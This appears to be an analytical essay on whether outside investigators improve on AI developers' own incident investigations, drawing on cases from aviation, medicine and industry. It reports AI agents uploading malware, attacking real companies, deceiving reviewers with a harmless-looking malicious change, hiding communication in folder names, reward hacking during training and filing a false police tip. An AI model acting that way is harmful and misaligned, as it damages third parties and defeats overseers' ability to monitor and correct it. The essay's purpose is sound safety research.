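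In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers install on their own machines, and fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the results that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier part of the record. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough, and that something during the run had biased how the model read it.

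Staff then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake fully explained this behaviour, weaker hints should have had more effect.

The July explanation fitted Claude Opus 4.7 even less well. Its reasoning identified the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clear statements about authorisation might therefore have prevented much of the harm in the Opus 4.7 incident, but would be a less reliable remedy for the other incident.

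The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says METR's agreement lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could still find that Anthropic's second explanation is wrong. But METR had published no findings on the incidents by 23 November 2026, almost eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the investigation. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research. That report is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

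METR should check at least two of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic decided that the fourth incident was no more severe than the others after examining it only briefly. It also concluded from its widened search that there were no further cases of similar severity, but in October it disclosed several more incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip* reports that in one of them an agent sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a homicide during automated testing. These cases may have been less severe or outside the search, but someone other than Anthropic should confirm that.

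### Outsiders or just more time

Both BP and Anthropic improved their explanations when they took longer, and outsiders usually finish last. BP's interim report took seven weeks, and the Chemical Safety Board took almost two years. Comparing the first internal account with the final outside one therefore gives outsiders credit for whatever the organisation would have discovered by itself in the meantime.

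A fairer comparison is between the outsiders' account and the last one the organisation produced without pressure to change it. By that measure, the gap at Texas City is smaller, because BP's final report already described management failures, and the gap in Cruise's technical explanation almost disappears. But the Navy was still accusing Hartwig until Sandia's experiments, and Microsoft left its crash-record explanation on its website for four months after telling the panel that the explanation was inaccurate. Extra time alone probably would not have closed those two gaps.

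The gains also vary by type:

| Case | New facts | Corrected causes | Changed remedies | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Weaknesses at BP's other refineries | Executives' decisions and weak regulation added | Pressure on the whole industry to protect or move trailers | Little, since BP disputed many findings |
| USS Iowa | Fast loading could ignite the powder | Accusation withdrawn, with no certain replacement | A halt to firing, then a new inquiry | None in the Navy's first finding |
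| Microsoft | The public learned that no crash record contained the key | Theft left unexplained, poor key management identified | Some security reforms, others already under way | None in the crash-record explanation |
| Cruise | The public learned how many staff knew of the dragging | Software fault mostly confirmed | Changes in leadership, but not the main software repair | Some, for the software diagnosis |
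| Anthropic | A fourth incident, found while staff prepared records for METR | None from outsiders so far | None from outsiders so far | None so far |

Many of the new facts were new only to the public. Microsoft's investigators knew that they had no crash record containing the key, and much of Cruise's staff knew about the dragging. Publishing such facts matters a great deal to victims and regulators, but it didn't help either company understand the failure. The outsiders improved the explanation mainly by testing an idea that the organisation had dismissed, as Sandia did, or by looking at managers, regulators and competitors. They added less on the technical question of what broke, which Cruise's engineers had answered correctly before them.

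This pattern fits the Hugging Face case only partly. Wijk and colleagues offered a different motive for the agents' behaviour, which corrected a fairly narrow point. But the older cases suggest that outside investigators may add more by examining areas that OpenAI placed out of scope, such as how its managers responded to warnings.

### What hospitals' investigations achieve

Hospitals have carried out thousands of root-cause analyses, so researchers can count results across many of them instead of relying on selected cases. They often sort remedies by strength. Weak remedies, such as training or a new policy, depend on people remembering to do something. Strong remedies change the equipment or the building to make the mistake difficult or impossible, for example by using a connector that won't fit the wrong tube.

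Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined 227 analyses from 36 public health services in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 48 per cent of the 1,137 recommendations in these analyses weak, 44 per cent medium and only 8 per cent strong. The sample is large, but the ratings are judgements about what ought to work and do not measure what happened to later patients.

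In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 analyses carried out over eight years at one large American academic medical institution. The most common types of solution were training, process changes and reminders of existing policy, and several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses. This is worrying, but the study could not show how many events there would have been without the analyses. A hospital that treats enough patients will see some events again even if its remedies halve their frequency.

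A systematic review by Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020), *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety*, found 21 relevant studies, only two of which established that root cause analysis had improved patient safety. Most of the other 19 weren't designed to measure its effect on patients, so they don't show that the method failed.

The weak remedies in these studies don't show that internal teams can't find the real causes, though supporters of outside investigation sometimes treat them as evidence of this. A team may know that understaffing caused an error and still recommend a training course, because it can arrange a course itself but cannot hire more nurses. An outside team with no authority over the budget would face the same obstacle, although it might be more willing to name the real cause in public.

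To measure what outsiders add, researchers would need to have an internal and an external team investigate the same events separately, then compare the causes and remedies each team found. No published study appears to have done this. England came close to making such a study possible in 2018, when a national body began to investigate certain deaths and severe injuries of mothers and babies. But its investigations replaced the hospitals' own, so most events still had only one full inquiry.

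The nearest evidence is *Each Baby Counts* (2017), a Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists report that collected British hospitals' reviews of babies who had died or suffered severe brain injuries during labour in 2015. Outside specialists read the reviews and found that about a quarter did not contain enough information to judge the care. In roughly three-quarters of the rest, they thought different care might have led to a different outcome. This is good evidence that many internal reviews were thin, and it doesn't depend on a few scandals. But the specialists mostly worked from the hospitals' paperwork and did not investigate the births again, so they could find gaps in the reviews more easily than they could correct the hospitals' conclusions about causes.

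### Why disagreements become famous

People remember the USS Iowa investigation because the Navy was wrong. If Sandia had agreed with the Navy, few people outside the service would discuss Sandia's report today. Well-known cases therefore make disagreement between insiders and outsiders look more common than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose outsiders re-examine 200 incidents, correct the organisation's explanation in 20 and confirm it in the other 180. If 80 per cent of the corrections become well known but only 5 per cent of the confirmations do, the public hears of 16 corrections and 9 confirmations. Outsiders then seem to have corrected the explanation in 64 per cent of cases, although the true figure is 10 per cent.

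The incidents that get a second investigation are also a biased sample. Congress sent the Navy's findings to outside experts because people already doubted them, and Cruise hired its investigators after regulators accused it of withholding information. A law requiring outside investigation of every serious incident would cover many where the first explanation was sound, so it would probably produce fewer corrections per investigation than these cases suggest.

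This doesn't mean that organisations' own explanations are usually right. The famous cases don't show how many wrong explanations have survived unchecked. If no outsider had examined the Iowa explosion, Hartwig would still be officially to blame, and nobody would count the case as an error.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a slightly more even sample, though they concern predicted risks rather than incidents. METR (2025) found the evidence in an early report on sabotage risk from Claude models generally clear and reasonably complete. The following March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It considered several supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR found that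 another report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. By November, METR agreed that this risk was low, despite doubts about the company's warning threshold.

In this small set, METR more often found fault with the quality of the argument than with the main conclusion. This disagreement is milder than the one over Hartwig, and may be closer to what routine outside review would produce. Anthropic's staff sometimes welcome the results. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the pace of research matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

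Even this sample depends on permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a less tolerant company could use the same right to block any review it disliked. The sample would then contain too many reviews that confirm the company's own findings, the opposite of the bias from the famous disasters.

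A reliable estimate of the correction rate would require outsiders to examine either every incident above a fixed threshold or a random selection, and to publish every result. They would also need many incidents. Ruling out a correction rate of 10 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 confirmations in a row, and AI companies have so far allowed outsiders to investigate only a handful of incidents.

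## Whether learned systems make the developer's analysis less reliable

The Navy could test Sandia's theory of the Iowa explosion by ramming powder until some of it exploded. An AI developer that suspects a model's training caused an incident can rarely test that explanation so directly. This may make the developer's own analysis less reliable, but it strengthens the case for outside investigators only if they can overcome the same difficulty.

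### From a line of code to a learned behaviour

Suppose the shop with the e-mail agent also uses an ordinary program to send invoices, and one day a customer gets someone else's invoice. An engineer gives the program the same order and sees the same mistake. She finds a line that looks up addresses by surname instead of customer number. When she corrects it, the invoice goes to the right person. When she puts the old line back, the mistake returns. Anyone with the code could repeat her test, so it hardly matters whether she works for the developer.

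Each of those steps is harder with the e-mail agent. Many ordinary programs stop with an error message at the point where they fail, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result.

Even reproducing the failure takes some work, because a language model's output is normally partly random. The same hostile e-mail may cause the failure on one run and not on the next, so investigators have to measure how often it happens, under conditions as close as possible to the original.

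Restoring those conditions can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each saved state. Tools in this environment sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had omitted the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

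A fixed script chose the actions in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an AI model's behaviour. The final scores did not change. The experiment is still a useful warning, because investigators might take agreement between several reruns as proof that the reruns match the incident.

Finding the source of the behaviour is harder still. The agent's habit of obeying strangers could come from text it learned from, from rewards later in training, or from both. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example pushed a model towards a particular output. They identify examples that may have contributed, but don't prove that they did. They are also awkward to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material by attempting tasks.

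To investigate the July break-in, OpenAI searched its training records for earlier examples of similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine and used that control to change the time. Rewarding such behaviour makes a model more likely to try similar things again, and OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

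This explanation is plausible and supported by real examples. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it might cheat more often simply because it has become better at finding ways to cheat. The most direct test would be an ablation, in which OpenAI retrained the model without rewarding those attempts and checked whether it still attacked outside systems. OpenAI instead inferred the link from searches of the models' reasoning, which is weaker evidence.

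Even an ablation is less conclusive than the engineer's test with the invoice program. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so a behaviour may disappear by chance. Ideally, researchers would train several models with the suspect data and several without it. That is very expensive for the largest models, and a cheaper test on a small model may miss a behaviour that appears only in a large one.

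Finally, the developer has to show that its remedy removed the tendency and not only the case that people noticed. OpenAI's repair of its shared server in early July did not remove the tendency. By 6 July the company had removed a shared password from new work and blocked the routes it knew about. Two days later, agents found they could put messages in folder names instead of files, and they built a new message board. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents while the earlier board was available.

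The case shows how a conventional fault and a learned behaviour can interact. The server had flaws that an engineer could find and repair, but agents exploited them during training and were sometimes rewarded for it. Repairing the server afterwards could not undo whatever the model had already learned.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that the e-mail agent obeys a hostile message in 1 run out of 1,000. Its developer retrains it, tests it 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the retraining had achieved nothing, the chance of this result would still be

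0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the developer needs a number of runs *n* for which 0.999^*n* = 0.05. This gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

So about 3,000 clean runs would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A remedy that only halved the original rate would still pass this test about 22 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs.

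Rates this low matter for widely used products. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the flattery problem. If each had one conversation a week, a failure in one conversation per million would affect about 500 people a week. Testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

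Investigators can make a rare failure easier to study by restarting the agent just before it went wrong, as Anthropic did with its own incidents. If the agent misbehaves in 80 per cent of restarts, two restarts without a remedy would both be clean only 4 per cent of the time. But the result applies only to that moment. A remedy might stop the agent from obeying a particular e-mail and leave it just as vulnerable to one with different wording.

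The calculation also assumes that the runs don't influence one another. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they recruited each other, so they are closer to one event than to 700. Testing whether such an event happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches would take 3,000 separate launches, each with tens of thousands of agents, and nobody is likely to pay for that. This is one good reason for OpenAI's plan to rely heavily on isolation and monitoring, which engineers can test more directly than a model's tendencies.

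### What developers found in their own post-mortems

Developers have published accounts of several failures, and these give a mixed picture of how well they can explain their own systems.

The best-known incident caused by training is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

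OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It then restored the previous version of the model. The return to more balanced answers was good evidence that the update had caused the problem, but it couldn't show which part was responsible. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes.

OpenAI was much more definite about why it had released the update. None of the tests that could delay a launch checked for flattery. A trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. These findings are fairly embarrassing, and OpenAI reached them despite the difficulty of explaining the model's behaviour.

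In 2026 OpenAI traced a less serious problem, its models' growing overuse of goblins and other creatures, to a more precise cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions, which implies a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses.

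However, removing the Nerdy personality couldn't fix the whole problem, because a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company also removed the faulty reward and filtered words for creatures out of the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a workaround, OpenAI instructed its coding tool not to mention goblins unless relevant.

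This is probably the clearest public example of a developer tracing a learned behaviour to a particular reward. But it was unusually easy to trace, since anyone can count the word "goblin", while no keyword identifies a willingness to ignore limits. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, a later fall in goblin mentions wouldn't show how much each change had contributed.

Conventional faults can be hard to find in an AI system too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in Claude's answers for some users in August and early September 2025 to three faults. The first sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent at its worst. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code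 into instructions for a chip, and it could make the model miss the most likely next word.

None of the three faults came from training, but Anthropic still needed weeks to sort them out. They overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's regular tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler flaw appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic suspected the flaw had also affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

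Anthropic had also misdiagnosed an earlier problem. It removed an old workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying fault, and the removal exposed a deeper one. But Anthropic could then establish the cause in a way that OpenAI could not with GPT-4o. Its engineers ran the suspect code on a different kind of processor, where it gave correct results, and sent the example to the compiler's developers.

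xAI also blamed a conventional fault after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. The company said that an update had restored outdated instructions, which told Grok among other things not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI reported that it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results. This is an ablation too, but a much cheaper one than removing part of the training data, because it doesn't require training the model again.

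xAI's explanation may well be right as far as it goes. It doesn't explain why a model that receives an instruction to be blunt would go on to praise Hitler, and the answer to that presumably lies in training. An outside investigator without access to the training data could hardly have taken the explanation further.

### What a model's written reasoning can explain

An agent's chain of thought may leave out what influenced its actions, so investigators who read it may still not learn why the agent acted.

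In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the questions were short, but the researchers knew why the answers changed because they had planted the hint.

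METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. METR based this conclusion partly on the models' design, which prevents them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and partly on their performance on four benchmarks when they could not reason in writing.

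The two findings are compatible. A model can use a hint without lengthy reasoning, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Planning a long attack without writing some of the plan down would be much harder. A METR researcher who spent several weeks at Anthropic played the part of an AI model and tried to get past the company's monitoring systems. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

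Written reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents in the July break-in were planning, but weaker evidence of their motives, which OpenAI and the outside researchers disagreed about. It can't reveal much about what in training caused their behavior, because a model has no record of its own training. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of Claude's break-ins because that explanation relied on what Claude wrote.

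This evidence may also become less reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. METR's conclusion relied partly on the companies' assurances that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable, the model might learn to write acceptable reasons for whatever it did. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this without training records.

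### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Several research groups have measured how well people and AI models can find the mistake that made an agent fail. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs averaging about 22 steps, and the task is to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. *AgenTracer* found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10 per cent accurate on this kind of problem. A small model trained for the purpose did better than much larger general models but was still far from reliable.

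Longer runs are probably harder to analyze. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps and asked computer science students to find the earliest error that mattered and was never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated the price of a room for one night as the price for two. Later checks corrected a different budget mistake but left this one in place. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the run ended.

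The researchers compared five existing methods with a new one of their own, using the same inexpensive AI model for all six. They also had different students examine some of the same runs:

| | Exact step | Within five steps | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 13.2% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| New method | 24.1% | 37.4% | 51.1% |
| Agreement between two students | 40.3% | 50.3% | 66.1% |

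The last row measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. A stronger AI model would probably score higher. But always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40.3 per cent of the time, more often than the best existing method.

The students' disagreements are more relevant to comparing developers with outsiders. The students had no stake in the answer and followed the same written rules, yet they chose different steps about 60 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. A developer and an outside team could therefore easily name different causes without either being biased. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that allows for several experts' views of the same failure.

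Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of them. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error and kept only those that then failed. This avoids arguments about what caused the failure. But the runs average only 7.5 steps, according to Zhang and colleagues, and an artificial error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself.

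Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the more basic objection that someone reading a transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened before it. They cite an earlier study in which agents often failed to check their work even in runs that succeeded. An investigator who looked only at failures might have blamed the missing checks.

Their own analysis of a set of attacks on agents illustrates a related mistake. The hostile text reached the agent through a response from an online service in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks they could classify, but 84.6 per cent of the tasks used that route. The figures are therefore no evidence that service responses were more dangerous than local files, though the first figure alone could make those responses look like the agents' main weakness.

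They want investigators to test a suspected cause by stopping the run just before the failure, changing one thing in the agent's record and letting the run continue. The shop could restore its agent to the moment it read the stranger's e-mail, then run it many times with the original message and many times with a harmless one of the same length. It could also keep the original message and change only the label that identifies the sender.

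The labeled source of a claim can affect how often a model corrects it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues showed models the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Someone who read only the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect that the label mattered.

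### AI models as analysts

The outside inquiry into the July break-in could not have relied on people to read every transcript. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token averages a bit less than a word). Even at a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need around 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 years of full-time work for the whole set.

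Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was one of the two models under investigation. They write that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

The analysis agents made some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could, but had to take much of it on trust. They believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

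One episode best illustrates Wijk's complaint that the agents' reasoning swayed his AI models. One of the July agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

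The researchers suspect that this made their picture of the agents' motives too charitable. They also think GPT-5.6 Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, since the same model had cooperated with other agents in July to do things it knew OpenAI didn't want. They found no specific case of lying, but were not confident they would have detected one.

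Using a model from another company would reduce the risk that the analyst is biased towards copies of itself, but OpenAI might refuse to let investigators send its confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. A simpler precaution would be to plant known deceptions in the transcripts and count how many the analysts find. If they found only 12 of 20, the investigators could estimate how many real deceptions the analysts had missed, provided the planted ones were about as hard to spot.

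### Which limits outsiders share

Most of these problems affect outsiders as much as the developer. An outside team needs the same 3,000 clean runs, reads the same incomplete reasoning and has to rely on AI analysts with the same faults. In some ways outsiders are worse off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be impossible for a model that researchers can reach only through a company's servers. An ablation of a large model would normally require the developer's data and computers. In July the outsiders could not run the main model, and they needed OpenAI to switch off the safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol before it would analyse the hacking properly.

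When an engineer finds the faulty line in the invoice program, her employer's preferences can't change the result of the test. But if the evidence fits both a misconfigured server and a habit from training, somebody has to judge which explanation is more likely, and the developer's interest in the cheaper one can more easily influence that judgement. The uncertainty makes every investigator less reliable, especially one who wants a particular answer.

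Outsiders may want a particular answer too. A group that studies misaligned AI might find a dangerous tendency more interesting than a broken server. In its post-mortem on three bugs, Anthropic denied that it reduces the quality of its models when demand is high, presumably because some users suspected it. If its account is right, those users had noticed a real problem and guessed the wrong cause. But outside investigators don't usually have to pay for retraining, so their preferences are unlikely to match the developer's.

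Shared assumptions also affect the developer more than outsiders, because the people who test a remedy often work closely with those who designed it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, partly because its work on related problems had not yet become part of the release process. Outsiders might have thought of such a test, but they might equally have missed it, since OpenAI's own expert testers noticed something odd but mostly described it as a change in tone.

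The choice of data similarly favours the developer. In July, this choice affected which transcripts the outsiders saw, and OpenAI alone decided which training runs to search and what to count as cheating. An outside team could ask for a random sample of training records and apply its own definition. This would show whether the reported increase in cheating depended on how OpenAI had measured it, though it would not prove what caused the behaviour.

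Researchers without an obvious stake can also be influenced by results they have already seen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp rightly disclose that they chose their main results from two sets after seeing both, though both sets supported the same point. An incident inquiry could avoid this problem if the developer and the outside investigators wrote down, before any reruns, which result would count against each explanation.

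Outsiders can also test a learned system on situations its developer has not seen. This matters because a developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the situations in its own tests until the model passes them but keeps the underlying tendency. Correcting a line of code carries much less of this risk. Outsiders could write 3,000 new hostile e-mails, keep them secret until the developer had retrained the shop's agent, and then count how many the agent obeyed. They would need access to the retrained agent but not to its training data or the developer's staff. They would have to write new e-mails for the next test, because the developer could train on the ones it had seen.

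## Public investigators in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

An outside team can test the shop's retrained e-mail agent only if the developer hands it over. Public investigators of plane crashes, nuclear incidents and chemical explosions rarely have this problem, because the law lets them examine evidence without the company's consent. They still need the company's engineers, who usually know the equipment best, and US agencies use those engineers in different ways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brings them into its investigation and directs their work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates the worst events itself but often just checks the operator's own analysis. The Chemical Safety Board runs a separate inquiry alongside the company's.

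### How crash investigators use the manufacturer

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigating air accidents. The rules cover accidents that kill or seriously injure someone or badly damage the aircraft, as well as serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. The country where the event took place normally investigates. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. A country with a special interest, usually because its citizens died, can send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, that expert may visit the scene, see the facts the investigators release and receive the final report.

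The investigating country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and a final one within a year if possible. It also sends a summary in a standard format to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The summary includes the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the type of event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a guide from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. The standard format makes it much easier to spot the same fault in different countries. Under the current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame.

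The NTSB investigates aviation accidents in the United States, as well as accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It conducts about 2,500 investigations a year with a staff of about 400, according to *The Party System*, a page on its website. That is more than six per employee, so the agency relies heavily on outside specialists.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recruits outside technical staff through what it calls the party system. The investigator in charge invites organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident. After a plane crash, these might be the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the investigation* requires the parties to supply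 qualified technical staff, who should, if practicable, have had no direct involvement in the accident. NTSB guidance excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

The specialists sign an NTSB form that requires them to follow the agency's directions and forbids any party to withhold relevant information. Their role is limited to helping document the evidence and establish the facts, though the parties may propose their own findings. NTSB staff draft the report, and the agency's five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the probable cause and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024).

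Companies have good reason to cooperate, since their engineers learn the facts early and can start on repairs. A company that breaks the rules may lose its place in the inquiry, but the NTSB can still subpoena its records.

A manufacturer's engineers may steer the inquiry away from the manufacturer's mistakes. The other parties reduce this risk. A pilots' union, for example, has little reason to let the manufacturer blame the pilot. But they help much less when only one party understands the machine.

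Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. A victim's family can still obtain the airline's own records through the courts, because the bar doesn't make the underlying facts secret. Companies don't have to follow the NTSB's recommendations, but the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

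### The NTSB's inquiry into an Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The parties to the inquiry were Uber, Volvo, which had built the car, and Arizona's transport department. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

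| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
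| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The employee took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as if she had just appeared, even though she was steadily crossing the road. The design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

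Most of this evidence came from Uber. The NTSB compared some of it with data from Volvo's recorders, and the two matched on the car's movements. But Volvo's recorders had no data on how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber for that.

The public investigator could check the employee's account more thoroughly. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and a streaming service's records showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

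The NTSB's report also includes simulations by both companies. Uber's software had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, so Volvo simulated how that system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its later software, which braked in time to prevent it. Each result favoured the company that produced it, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB made the more cautious finding that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

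Self-driving cars normally learn to recognise objects from many examples, so this was probably in part a failure of a learned system. The NTSB's explanation mostly concerns the rules engineers had written around the learned part. The investigators identified the wrong classifications and their consequences, but did not trace the errors to training data.

Uber didn't need such an explanation to make its repair. Its new software keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, which helps regardless of why it changed. This is encouraging for failures that ordinary software can contain, but it helps less with the July break-in, where a central question was why the agents chose to attack another company.

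The NTSB could also examine how Uber managed its tests. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers, even though checks over less than a year had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers as contributing factors. The METR and Redwood researchers could not investigate similar questions about OpenAI's managers.

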